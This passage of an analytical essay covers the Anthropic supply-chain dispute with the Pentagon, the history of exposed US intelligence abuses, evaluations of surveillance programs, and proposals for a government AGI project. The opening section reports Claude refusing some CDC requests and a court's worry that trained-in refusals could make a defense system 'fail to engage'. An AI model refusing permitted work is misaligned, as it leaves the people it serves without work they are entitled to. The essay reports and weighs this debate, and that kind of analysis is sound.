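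A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the government under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever the motive. He thought the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

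Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial version, which has more restrictions than the one for national security customers. The incident is better evidence for the general worry about refusals than for any suspicion of sabotage.

Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline to do business with it. But he said that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

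The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, while Lin's order still blocks the rest, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had overturned three major panel rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

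The dispute is over how far the department may penalise a company that refuses, beyond choosing another supplier, which neither Anthropic nor Lin contested it may do. Under the appeals court's reading, a company that builds its limits into a product risks being excluded from other firms' defense contracts as well as its own.

Hegseth's argument about elected leaders is serious, since voters have no say in Anthropic's terms of service. But "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the government's reading of the law, and officials had secretly interpreted Section 215 to cover nearly every American's telephone records. A company's refusal is also a weak substitute for public rules when competitors are willing to sell. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

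Anthropic would have had trouble enforcing its limits even if the department had accepted them, because they existed only in the contract and the company could not see what officials asked Claude to do. If someone had used Claude for mass surveillance on a classified network, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from an insider.

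## How abuses became public

Americans learned of most major intelligence abuses from reporters, leakers and, in one case, burglars. Official inquiries were the first to expose only two of seven well-documented secret programs (SHAMROCK and MKUltra), and both inquiries began because of a newspaper story.

### Seven programs and their delays

| Program | Began | First substantial exposure | Years between | Route |
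|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | December 1973 | 17 | Burglary, then a lawsuit |
| CIA mail opening | 1953 | December 1974 | 22 | Press |
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | October 1975 | 30 | Congress, after a press leak |
| MKUltra | 1953 | June 1975 | 22 | Presidential commission, using an internal report |
| Warrantless surveillance | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 | Leak to the press |
| CIA secret prisons | 2002 | November 2005 | 4 | Leak to the press |
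| Bulk telephone records | October 2001 | June 2013 | 12 | Leak to the press |

All seven programs were large, and official inquiries later confirmed them and established roughly when they began. They are not a random sample, and the list excludes any program that remains undiscovered.

Some of the dates are debatable. The FBI was opening mail by 1940, long before the CIA did. *The Washington Post* described harsh CIA interrogations abroad in December 2002, three years before it revealed the network of prisons. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA had a huge database of telephone records, but two of the three companies it named denied supplying them, and the paper could not confirm that those two had taken part.

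Delays seem to have become much shorter since the 1970s, but this may be partly because the table can't include programs that are still secret. A program that began in 2001 and stays secret for 30 years can't be added until 2031.

### The burglary in Media

On 8 March 1971, eight people broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. According to KQED, they hoped that the heavyweight title fight between Muhammad Ali and Joe Frazier that evening would distract attention. They suspected, but had no proof, that the FBI had infiltrated the antiwar movement. WHYY's *How to break into the FBI* reports that they left with more than 1,000 documents.

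The burglars mailed copies to several reporters and to two members of Congress, who gave theirs back to the FBI. *The Washington Post* published a front-page story on 24 March, although the attorney general had asked it not to. One memo encouraged agents to interview more activists because this would "enhance the paranoia" and suggest there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox".

One of the stolen papers was labeled "COINTELPRO—New Left", which meant nothing to outsiders. Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, noticed the label in March 1972, according to Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute. Stern asked for an explanation, sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and received the first memos in December 1973, 19 months after J. Edgar Hoover died.

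Congress then tried to investigate but made slow progress. At a hearing on 20 November 1974, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *FBI Counterintelligence Programs*, Don Edwards, a congressman and former FBI agent, traced his subcommittee's interest to the burglary and Stern's lawsuit. The committee's chairman had asked Congress's auditors in June to review FBI operations, but they still had no access. He had also asked repeatedly for the Justice Department's own report on COINTELPRO. A newspaper printed the story on the morning Edwards was due to hear about it.

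The FBI searched for the burglars for five years and never found them. Most of them identified themselves in 2014, according to IRE, an association of investigative reporters.

### The Family Jewels

In May 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger learned that the agency had helped two of the Watergate burglars, both former CIA officers, with "dirty tricks" for President Nixon. He ordered senior officials to report anything the CIA had done that might exceed its legal authority. As Blanton (2007) recounts in *The CIA's Family Jewels*, the replies filled 693 pages and became known as the "family jewels." William Colby, who drafted the order and soon succeeded Schlesinger, told a few senior legislators about the file, but they did not make it public.

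On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War, and that a search of the agency's files had produced evidence of dozens of other illegal activities, including break-ins and mail opening. Nine days later William Colby, the CIA director, gave the Justice Department a list of 18 legally doubtful matters. They included assassination plots and the imprisonment of a Soviet defector, which "might be regarded as a violation of the kidnapping laws".

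Colby briefed President Gerald Ford on the file on 3 January 1975. Ford promptly set up a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, and the Senate created the Church Committee later that month. The CIA had held its own list of probable crimes for 19 months, but no public inquiry began until a newspaper reported on it.

The Rockefeller Commission's *The CIA's Mail Intercepts* shows how officers had prepared for exposure. According to a 1962 memo, no cover story would work because there was no legal excuse, but the CIA could probably "hush up" the affair and, if that failed, find a scapegoat. Some of the people who might have objected preferred not to know. J. Edward Day, postmaster general under President Kennedy, testified that when the CIA's director came to tell him something "very secret", he said he would rather not hear it. But in a memo written the next day, the CIA claimed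 that it had withheld "no relevant details".

### How investigators found SHAMROCK

L. Britt Snider was one of two young staff members the Church Committee assigned to investigate the NSA. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, he recalls that they found nothing for weeks. Congress's researchers sent them an inaccurate magazine article and one paragraph from a government manual, and retired NSA employees complained to them about parking spaces.

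In May 1975 the committee received the Family Jewels, which mentioned the NSA twice. One mention was of a New York office where the agency copied telegrams. Snider asked for an explanation, and the NSA eventually said the subject was so sensitive that it would brief only the committee's chairman and vice-chairman. After *The New York Times* reported in August that the NSA had eavesdropped on Americans' international messages, the agency agreed to brief Snider.

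The Ford administration refused to let anyone testify about SHAMROCK in public, so Church described the program himself at a hearing in October. Attorney General Edward Levi then asked the committee not to publish its report. He was particularly worried about naming the three telegraph companies, which had received no payment and might face lawsuits. Snider had made the same argument inside the committee. The members voted largely along party lines to publish the report.

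SHAMROCK shows why official inquiries still matter after a leak. Hersh had not known about the telegrams, and a reporter could not have made the companies' executives testify. But the investigators needed the CIA's list to know what to ask, and it took a second newspaper story to get them an answer.

### A story held for a year

By autumn 2004 James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of *The New York Times* knew about President Bush's warrantless surveillance program. One of their sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had called the paper from a pay phone. Officials told the paper's editors that publication would alert terrorists and that everyone involved was satisfied the program was legal. But the deputy attorney general and the FBI director had been ready to resign over its legality that March. The editors held the story, and voters re-elected Bush in November without knowing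 about the program.

Risen then decided to include the story in a book due out in January 2006. Bush invited the paper's publisher and executive editor to the Oval Office and asked them again not to print it, but they published it on 16 December 2005. The editors said that further reporting had shown more serious legal doubts inside the government than officials had admitted. Like the congressional committees, the editors had relied on briefings from officials who misled them.

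Bush confirmed part of the program the next day. Lawsuits and congressional hearings followed, and in 2008 Congress ordered inspectors general to review the whole program. The FBI spent years looking for the paper's sources. Its search led prosecutors to charge Thomas Drake, though not as a source for the story. They never charged Tamm.

### Edward Snowden

Snowden was 29 and worked in Hawaii for Booz Allen Hamilton, an NSA contractor, when he gave reporters a large collection of secret documents. On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the court order for Verizon's call records. The next day *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* described PRISM, and on 9 June Snowden identified himself.

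The documents were harder to dismiss than *USA Today*'s 2006 story, because a company could not plausibly deny a signed court order. Within eight months, the surveillance court had published its reasons for allowing bulk collection, and both a presidential review group and the privacy board had recommended ending the program as it then worked.

Snowden says he first raised his concerns with more than ten people at work. The NSA said it found only one relevant email, in which he asked about legal authorities.

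Prosecutors charged Edward Snowden with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act, each carrying up to ten years in prison. He had gone to Hong Kong to meet reporters and then flew to Moscow, where he became stranded after the United States cancelled his passport. Russia gave him asylum and, in 2022, citizenship.

### The Espionage Act

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, two months after the United States entered the First World War. The act makes it a crime to knowingly give national defense information to someone who is not entitled to it. Prosecutors generally have to show that the defendant had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country, but not that it did. A provision from 1950, the basis for one of the charges against Snowden, covers any disclosure of secrets about intercepted communications to an unauthorized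 person.

The Espionage Act has no public interest defence, so someone who gives secrets to a reporter cannot ask a jury to acquit because the public deserved to know. At Daniel Ellsberg's trial in 1973, his lawyer asked why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, and the judge would not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct. If Edward Snowden stood trial, the jury would probably never hear that an appeals court had found the telephone program he exposed to be illegal, though he could tell the judge about his motives at sentencing.

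The government's best argument is that an employee who sees one part of a program may badly misjudge the whole, and the damage from a mistake cannot be undone. A trial about whether a leak served the public might also force prosecutors to reveal more secrets. Canada has tried to address the first concern by allowing a public interest defence for revealing official crimes, but normally only if the person reported the matter internally first.

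### What harm leaks have done

Officials often describe the damage from leaks in strong terms and keep the evidence secret. In December 2013 the Defense Intelligence Agency called the scope of what Snowden had compromised "staggering", but the government blacked out nearly all the supporting detail when it released part of the assessment. The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to privacy. That is a fair criticism of how much he took, but it doesn't establish which documents, if any, reached a foreign government. Snowden says he carried none to Russia.

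In 2014 two private companies studied whether the leaks had changed how jihadist groups encrypt their messages. Recorded Future found that the groups had released new tools more quickly after the leaks. Flashpoint found no significant change in the underlying encryption methods. Both findings could be right, since a new tool can use the same encryption.

Officials have sometimes retreated from their first warnings. After Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, leaked hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic records in 2010, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff said that WikiLeaks, which published the records, might already have blood on its hands. Robert Carr, the general who led the Pentagon's review of the damage, testified in 2013 that he knew of no one who had been killed because the records named them.

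Exposing individuals is more clearly dangerous. Gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December 1975, after a magazine and a Greek newspaper printed his name. The Church Committee had not named him, but the killing drew public attention away from the abuses, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office.

### A formula for failing secrets

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret. He mainly wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each person who knows has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose. If *N* people know, the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is:

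L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person talks in a given year, and the rest of the formula accumulates that risk over time. Grimes published a correction five weeks later because the original formula was wrong for groups that grow or shrink, though it still holds when the number of people stays constant (Grimes 2016, *Correction*).

He estimated *p*, the chance that any one person who knows a secret will expose it in a given year, from three exposed secrets: the NSA's PRISM program, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million, and the FBI case the highest, about 245 in a million. At the lowest value, a secret known to 5,000 people has about a 2 percent chance of exposure in any one year and about an 18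 percent chance over ten years.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in ten years, lowest *p* | Chance of exposure in ten years, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0% | 68.4% |
| 5,000 | 18.3% | 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 68.5% | Over 99.99% |

The gap between the columns shows that the formula can predict little about any particular program. Grimes got the PRISM value by assuming that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about it, which he admitted was far too many. If only 1,000 knew, *p* would be 30 times higher, and a secret shared by 500 people would have a 45 percent chance of coming out within ten years, rather than 2 percent.

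Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that three cases are too few to support the estimate and that all three had been exposed. Secrets that were kept would lower the estimate, but nobody can count them. Hagen also points out that a leak exposes a program only if people believe the leak.

The assumption of constant risk is also doubtful. Someone who believes in a program is less likely to talk than a colleague who thinks it is illegal, and fear of prison may keep both quiet. Grimes left out exposure by outsiders, so his formula does not cover the burglars in Media. His general point that risk rises with the number of people who know is sound, but his percentages are little more than illustrations.

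### Goldsmith's case for the watchers

Jack Goldsmith, who led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, was among the lawyers who rejected the legal basis for collecting internet records in bulk. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argued that presidents after 2001 faced more effective checks than their critics believed. Reporters, government lawyers, inspectors general, judges and human rights groups all watched the president, and each could use what the others found. He thought that together they had forced Bush to change his counterterrorism policies, so that the versions Barack Obama inherited had survived legal and political scrutiny.

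Some of the evidence supports him. The lawyers' threat to resign stopped the collection of internet records for a few months in 2004, and the CIA suspended its harsh interrogations after its inspector general's report that year. The public did not yet know about the collection, though newspapers had already described harsh CIA interrogations. In September 2006, ten months after the *Post* revealed the secret prisons, Bush acknowledged them and moved the remaining prisoners to Guantánamo.

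But insiders often changed a program's legal basis or methods without stopping it for long. The NSA resumed collecting internet records under a court order, and the Justice Department approved harsh interrogation again in 2005. By the time Goldsmith's book appeared, surveillance court judges, both intelligence committees and government lawyers had known about the bulk collection of telephone records for years. They had corrected some violations, but the collection continued, and the public had no confirmation of it until Snowden's leak, a year after the book.

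## Whether secret programs worked as claimed

Intelligence officials often defend a controversial program by saying it saves lives. Less than two weeks after Edward Snowden's first leak, NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress that surveillance had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist attacks. Reviewers with access to classified files later checked that claim and similar ones about the CIA's harsh interrogations. They rejected most of the claims about bulk telephone records and interrogation but found Section 702 surveillance valuable.

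### What would have happened otherwise

A program's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose one of the hostile state's missiles fails in flight six months after the CIA sold the state the faulty chips. The CIA could report a success, but some missiles fail anyway. If three in ten failed before the sale and four in ten afterwards, the chips probably caused only about a quarter of the later failures, and with so few launches even that increase could be due to chance.

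Officials usually claim only that a program "contributed to" a success. This can be true if investigators used anything the program produced, even if they would have succeeded without it.

Najibullah Zazi planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA intercepted his urgent question about explosives because it was using Section 702 to monitor the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The bulk telephone records later gave the FBI a new number for an accomplice it already knew about. The privacy board concluded that the plot might have succeeded without Section 702, but it did not conclude this about the telephone records. Its conclusion about Section 702 is debatable because British police had already come across the courier's address, so a court order for that one account might also have caught the message.

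### The 54 plots

Alexander's figure soon became 54. The NSA classified 42 of these as plots and 12 as cases of people giving terrorists money or other support. Only 13 had any link to the United States. Section 702 surveillance had contributed to 53 of the cases and the telephone records to 12, but politicians cited all 54 when they defended the telephone records. When Senator Patrick Leahy pressed him in October 2013, Alexander conceded that the telephone records had been decisive in only one case, or perhaps two.

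That December, a review group appointed by President Obama concluded that the telephone records were "not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could have obtained what they needed in time with ordinary court orders. The group's five members included Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA.

The privacy board published its review in January 2014, and its chairman presented the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine 2014). The board had examined the 12 cases using classified documents and briefings, and asked what the program had added to the information the FBI already had. It found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation. The records had mostly either supplied more contacts for known suspects, which largely duplicated the FBI's own work,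 or shown that a foreign plot had no American connection.

Two of the board's five members dissented. They thought their colleagues had defined success too narrowly, since a tool that rules out an American connection lets investigators concentrate on other leads. That benefit is real but much smaller than the one Alexander had claimed.

The telephone records program came closest to a success in the prosecution of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver. The FBI had investigated him in 2003 and closed the case. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his number was in indirect contact with one linked to Somali extremists, and agents reopened the case. John Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, told senators that it came close to being a case that would have failed without the program. But Moalin had sent about $8,500 to a militant group and had not planned an attack, and the privacy board thought the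 FBI might have found him anyway. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 2020 read the classified file and wrote that it did not support any impression officials may have given that the telephone records were important to the case.

### How many leads led anywhere

Reviewers can avoid arguing over selected successes by counting everything a program produced, or a random sample of it.

| Program | What reviewers counted | Result |
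|---|---|---|
| FBI domestic intelligence, 1974 | 17,528 investigations of individuals, estimated from a sample | 1.3% led to a conviction; about 2% gave advance knowledge of any activity |
| Warrantless surveillance, 2001–04 | A sample of the NSA's tips to the FBI | 1.2% made a "significant contribution" |
| Warrantless wiretapping, August 2004 to January 2006 | All tips from intercepted messages | None proved useful |
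| Bulk telephone records | 225 people in terrorism cases since September 2001 | Started at most 1.8% of the cases |
| Narrower telephone program, 2015–19 | 15 intelligence reports | Two told the FBI something it didn't know |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the programs. The 1974 figures come from a GAO audit that the Church Committee cited as evidence that broad political surveillance had achieved little. GAO chose its cases at random, so the FBI could not pick the best ones, but the auditors had to rely heavily on summaries that FBI staff wrote. The "activity" in the 2 percent of cases with advance knowledge could also be legal, such as a march.

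The figures for warrantless surveillance come from FBI studies described in the inspectors general's 2009 review of President Bush's program. Most of that review stayed classified until 2015. The FBI counted a tip as a significant contribution if it helped identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Many agents still thought the tips were worth checking because any one of them might matter.

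Secrecy also reduced the program's value. The CIA's inspector general found that too few working-level staff had access to the program to make full use of what it produced. FBI agents complained that tips lacked enough context to show why a phone number was suspicious.

New America, a Washington research institute, compiled the 225 terrorism cases from court records and press reports. The 1.8 percent represents four people, Moalin and his three co-defendants. Informants, tips from the public and other traditional methods started most of the investigations. New America could easily have missed some of the NSA's work, because prosecutors were not telling defendants about it. But the reviewers with security clearances reached much the same conclusion about the telephone records.

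The clearest figures are for the narrower program that replaced bulk collection in 2015. In February 2020, the privacy board reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and had produced two reports that gave the FBI new information, or roughly $50 million for each. After one of them, agents looked into a person and took no further action. The other led them to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA had shut the program down before the board's report was released, after weighing its value against its cost and technical problems.

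### The CIA's twenty successes

In November 2005, days after *The Washington Post* revealed the CIA's secret prisons, Jose Rodriguez, the head of the agency's clandestine service, had 92 videotapes destroyed. The tapes showed the detention and questioning of two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. *The New York Times* reported the destruction in December 2007. CIA director Michael Hayden assured the Senate Intelligence Committee that written cables gave an adequate record, so its staff read them. The staff found that the interrogations had been much harsher than the CIA had told Congress, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full study. A prosecutor investigated the destruction of the tapes but charged no one.

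The committee's staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. To test whether harsh interrogation had worked, they examined the 20 successes that the CIA had cited most often to presidents, Justice Department lawyers and Congress. They used the cables to establish who said what and when. If a prisoner gave the information before the harsh treatment began, or if the CIA already had it from another source, the treatment could not have been necessary. The committee concluded that all 20 claims were wrong in fundamental respects.

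For example, the CIA credited its interrogation of Abu Zubaydah for the arrest of Jose Padilla, whom officials accused of planning to set off a radioactive bomb. But Abu Zubaydah had described Padilla to FBI agents in April 2002, and Padilla was in custody by May, almost three months before the CIA began waterboarding Abu Zubaydah. The CIA later conceded that it had sometimes got the order of these events wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee's Republican minority replied that Abu Zubaydah had already gone without sleep for most of several days when he talked about Padilla, so it was misleading to treat the April questioning as free of coercion.

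The CIA and the committee also disagreed about how the agency found the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden. The committee's staff found that the CIA had collected much about the courier from other sources, and that the prisoner who described his role most accurately, Hassan Ghul, did so before his harsh treatment. The CIA answered that Ghul gave more concrete details afterwards. It added that two other prisoners had lied about the courier after harsh interrogation, which made him look more important.

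Both the CIA and the minority also criticised the staff for interviewing nobody. CIA officers had good reason not to talk while the Justice Department was considering charges against them, but that inquiry ended in August 2012, four months before the committee approved its report. The staff did have records of earlier interviews by the CIA's inspector general. New interviews might have explained how analysts used a piece of information, but they would probably not have affected findings based on the dates of the cables.

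John Brennan, the CIA's director when the study came out in December 2014, said it was "unknowable" whether harsh treatment had caused prisoners to provide useful information. That may well be right for information that came after the treatment, because nobody can go back and question the same prisoner without it. But it also undermines the CIA's original case for the methods. For years the agency had told the lawyers who approved them that harsh treatment produced intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise.

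### Where reviewers found real value

The privacy board reported on Section 702 in July 2014, less than six months after rejecting the claims made for the telephone records program. The same five members had similar access and asked similar questions, and this time they unanimously found the program valuable. They reviewed about 50 terrorism cases, most of them entirely abroad. In about 30, information from Section 702 first identified an unknown suspect or plot. Because the government supplied the cases, they are weak evidence of how often the program succeeds. But identifying an unknown suspect or plot is much stronger evidence of the program's value than contributing to an investigation already under way.

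In 2023 a later board again accepted the program's overall value, but it had become deeply divided over searches for Americans. Its three Democrats found little to show the value of the nearly five million such searches the FBI had run between 2019 and 2022. They wanted access to the results to require the surveillance court's approval, except in emergencies or when the person consented. The two Republicans thought this would prevent many useful searches, including some that help the FBI warn Americans targeted by foreign hackers.

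Even people who want a warrant requirement generally accept that the collection is useful. Senator Dick Durbin, who proposed such a requirement in 2024, has called Section 702 "an important tool for gathering foreign intelligence", according to the Congressional Record. Supporters of the present rules often cite successes that don't settle whether searches for Americans' messages should require a warrant. Officials say that Section 702 contributed to the 2022 drone strike that killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). He was a foreigner abroad, and nothing public suggests that the strike depended on searching for an American's messages without a warrant.

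The FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell by about 90 percent between 2023 and 2024. If most of those searches had been important, the FBI should have lost some cases as a result. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) reports that, according to former NSA general counsel Glenn Gerstell, the Justice Department's inspector general and the privacy board's staff both wondered whether the FBI had become too cautious. But the uncounted searches through the FBI's filtering tool make the size of the fall uncertain. Gerstell thinks most of those searches would have complied with the rules, but acknowledges that the data to check this are missing.

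### Why the 2026 lapse tested so little

Congress seemed to have created a natural experiment when it let Section 702 lapse in June 2026. Senator Tom Cotton warned that even a gap of a few weeks could be deadly (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves on national security*). Senator Mark Warner told The Washington Times (2026) that without the law's protection from lawsuits, communications companies would stop supplying messages.

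So far Warner's forecast looks wrong. In November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reported that the number of messages collected had not fallen substantially, though he argued that companies might refuse to comply if Congress waited too long. McDaniel notes that a company defying the existing orders would risk a fine of $250,000 a day.

Clayton's testimony is good evidence that the legal fallback worked, especially since he wanted the law renewed. But it doesn't show whether Section 702 prevents attacks, because the collection never stopped. A count of messages alone also doesn't show whether the most useful ones still arrived.

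The March expiry of the court's approval may not provide a clean test of Section 702 either. According to Banner and Backbone, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argues that if the government applies for new certifications, the old ones remain in force until the court rules. If collection did stop, the NSA would turn to individual court orders and its powers to intercept messages outside the United States. A comparison would then measure how much Section 702 adds to those tools, which is the right question for Congress, but an answer would take years because terrorist plots are rare.

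### Why the errors tend towards overclaiming

Officials choose which successes to describe. An agency that follows 10,000 leads and presents its best five can make a poor program look impressive without saying anything false. It has a strong reason to do so when a law or a budget is about to expire. CyberScoop reports that the administration released new examples of Section 702's successes only as the April 2026 deadline for renewing it approached. They included a claim that the program had stopped an attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. The claim may be true, but outsiders can't tell what Section 702 added to the other intelligence on that plot.

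Figures on how often a program is used can also be mistaken for evidence that it works. Cotton said that "well over half of every item" in the president's daily briefing comes from Section 702. The government's figure measures only the share of the briefing that relies on Section 702 information, and an article may draw on several sources.

Most officials who say a secret program worked probably believe it. An agent who makes an arrest after receiving an NSA tip will remember the tip, and nobody reruns the investigation without it. People who doubt the claim usually lack clearance to read the file, and those who have read it may not be allowed to publish what they know. Outsiders can't even see routine evidence on how well agencies follow the rules. Banner and Backbone notes that the last four semiannual Section 702 compliance reports sent to Congress were still classified when the privacy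 board's staff examined the program in April 2026.

### What reviewers may miss

Agencies sometimes hold back their best evidence that a program works because releasing it would help their targets. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that releasing examples of Section 702's successes "choreographed to the adversary what we could do". Reviewers with clearances can see secret evidence, but they still depend on what agencies show them and on who agrees to talk. Several senior Bush administration officials, including the lawyer John Yoo and former CIA director George Tenet, declined interviews for the 2009 review of warrantless surveillance.

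Reviews that count terrorist plots also leave out much of what intelligence is for. Barnes says that much of Section 702's value in his time came from stopping foreign hackers. Surveillance may also hinder terrorists who are never caught, a benefit no case file would record. For instance, it may make them send messages by hand, which is slower.

Programs meant to prevent rare disasters are even harder to assess. Suppose a program costs $25 million a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of preventing an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. It would prevent an average of $100 million of damage a year, four times its cost, yet a review covering four years would have a 96 percent chance of finding no success. Morell made a similar argument after signing the review group's report. He wrote that the telephone program had to succeed only once to be invaluable, and that it would probably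 have prevented the September 11 attacks.

Defenders could say this of almost any program, even after years without a success, so they also need to explain what it would find that other tools would not. For the telephone records, officials usually pointed to the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had called a safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The privacy board was not persuaded, because the government already knew the safe house's number and could have requested records of its calls with the United States without collecting everyone else's.

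## Plans for a government AGI project and the Manhattan Project precedent

Since 2024, several people have urged the US government to take charge of building AGI. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that the government is running a classified AGI project. The Manhattan Project is still a useful comparison because it shows how little Congress can know about an enormous secret program. Congress later created an unusually powerful committee to oversee nuclear work, with mixed results.

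### Who has proposed one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known plan in June 2024, two months after the company fired him. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to do little until something frightened them, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure. They would then act as suddenly as they did over Covid in March 2020. The leading companies would merge under government direction, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

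Aschenbrenner mainly predicted a government AGI project, but he also argued for one. He thought AI much smarter than people ("superintelligence") would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that no company's chief executive should command it alone. He trusted the government more because courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained its power for centuries. COINTELPRO ran for fifteen years under the same institutions, so their age is less reassuring than he suggested. He did want Congress involved, and proposed that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

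In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations that year, according to MeriTalk. Congress has not created such a program.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that had studied AI risks for the State Department, spent a year examining how a national project might work and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and former special forces soldiers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) called for strong oversight and something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for this, because a US president can order a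 nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

### Who would own the models

| Form | Who owns the models | Who does the research | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The government | Government staff, or contractors in government facilities | The Manhattan Project |
| State-led consortium | The partners, under an agreement with the government | Mostly company staff at shared secure sites | Aschenbrenner's plan |
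| Private laboratories under security control | The companies | Company staff whom the government has vetted | No full example yet |

Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the government, AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power, rather than literal nationalisation. He compared the likely relationship to the one between the Pentagon and Boeing. The commission also seemed to favour working through companies, since it wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with them. Some people in the industry wanted to go further. During a tour of one AI company, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalising the work.

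The choice affects oversight, because records that stay with a company are harder for the public and inspectors general to get than those of a government laboratory. Agencies already use companies' models on classified networks, but as customers they may have no say over how a company trains its next model.

### The argument for secrecy

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has a working copy of the model. Harris and Harris wrote that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. They cited insiders' accounts and public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who took trade secrets to Chinese firms. This is good evidence that theft happens, but it does not show that spies have penetrated every company. Outsiders can't check many of the details, because their published report is heavily redacted and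 most of its witnesses are anonymous.

A former special forces soldier told the Harrises that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data centre. The security chief at one such site, worth about $2 billion, said it would take at least six months to get the site running again. But cheap additions to the building could block the simplest version of the attack, so the risk of sabotage is a clearer argument for better protection than for a national project.

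Aschenbrenner argued that secrecy could also make AI development safer. A country with a clear lead could delay a risky training run for three months, but not if a rival had just stolen its latest model. He thought protection against Chinese spies would require constant monitoring of researchers and limits on their freedom to leave. These are serious reasons to guard model weights and technical methods, but much weaker reasons to hide the project's existence, its budget or the name of the person in charge.

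### The case against a national project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that China would respond if the United States tried to build a weapon that might let it dominate China permanently. China could steal the technology, sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, bomb the data centres. A giant computing site in the desert would also be hard to hide from satellites.

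They thought the threat of sabotage could instead deter each country from racing for dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. It is uncertain whether this would work, because a rival would have to notice a dangerous advance in time and be able to stop it. Private data centres also face the threat of sabotage, but a declared national race for superintelligence would probably alarm China more than companies selling chatbots and coding tools do.

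Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought raised a different objection in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They worried mainly that a single project would concentrate power, because nobody else would have comparable AI to resist its misuse. They also doubted that it would necessarily be more secure, since it might provoke China to try much harder to steal from it.

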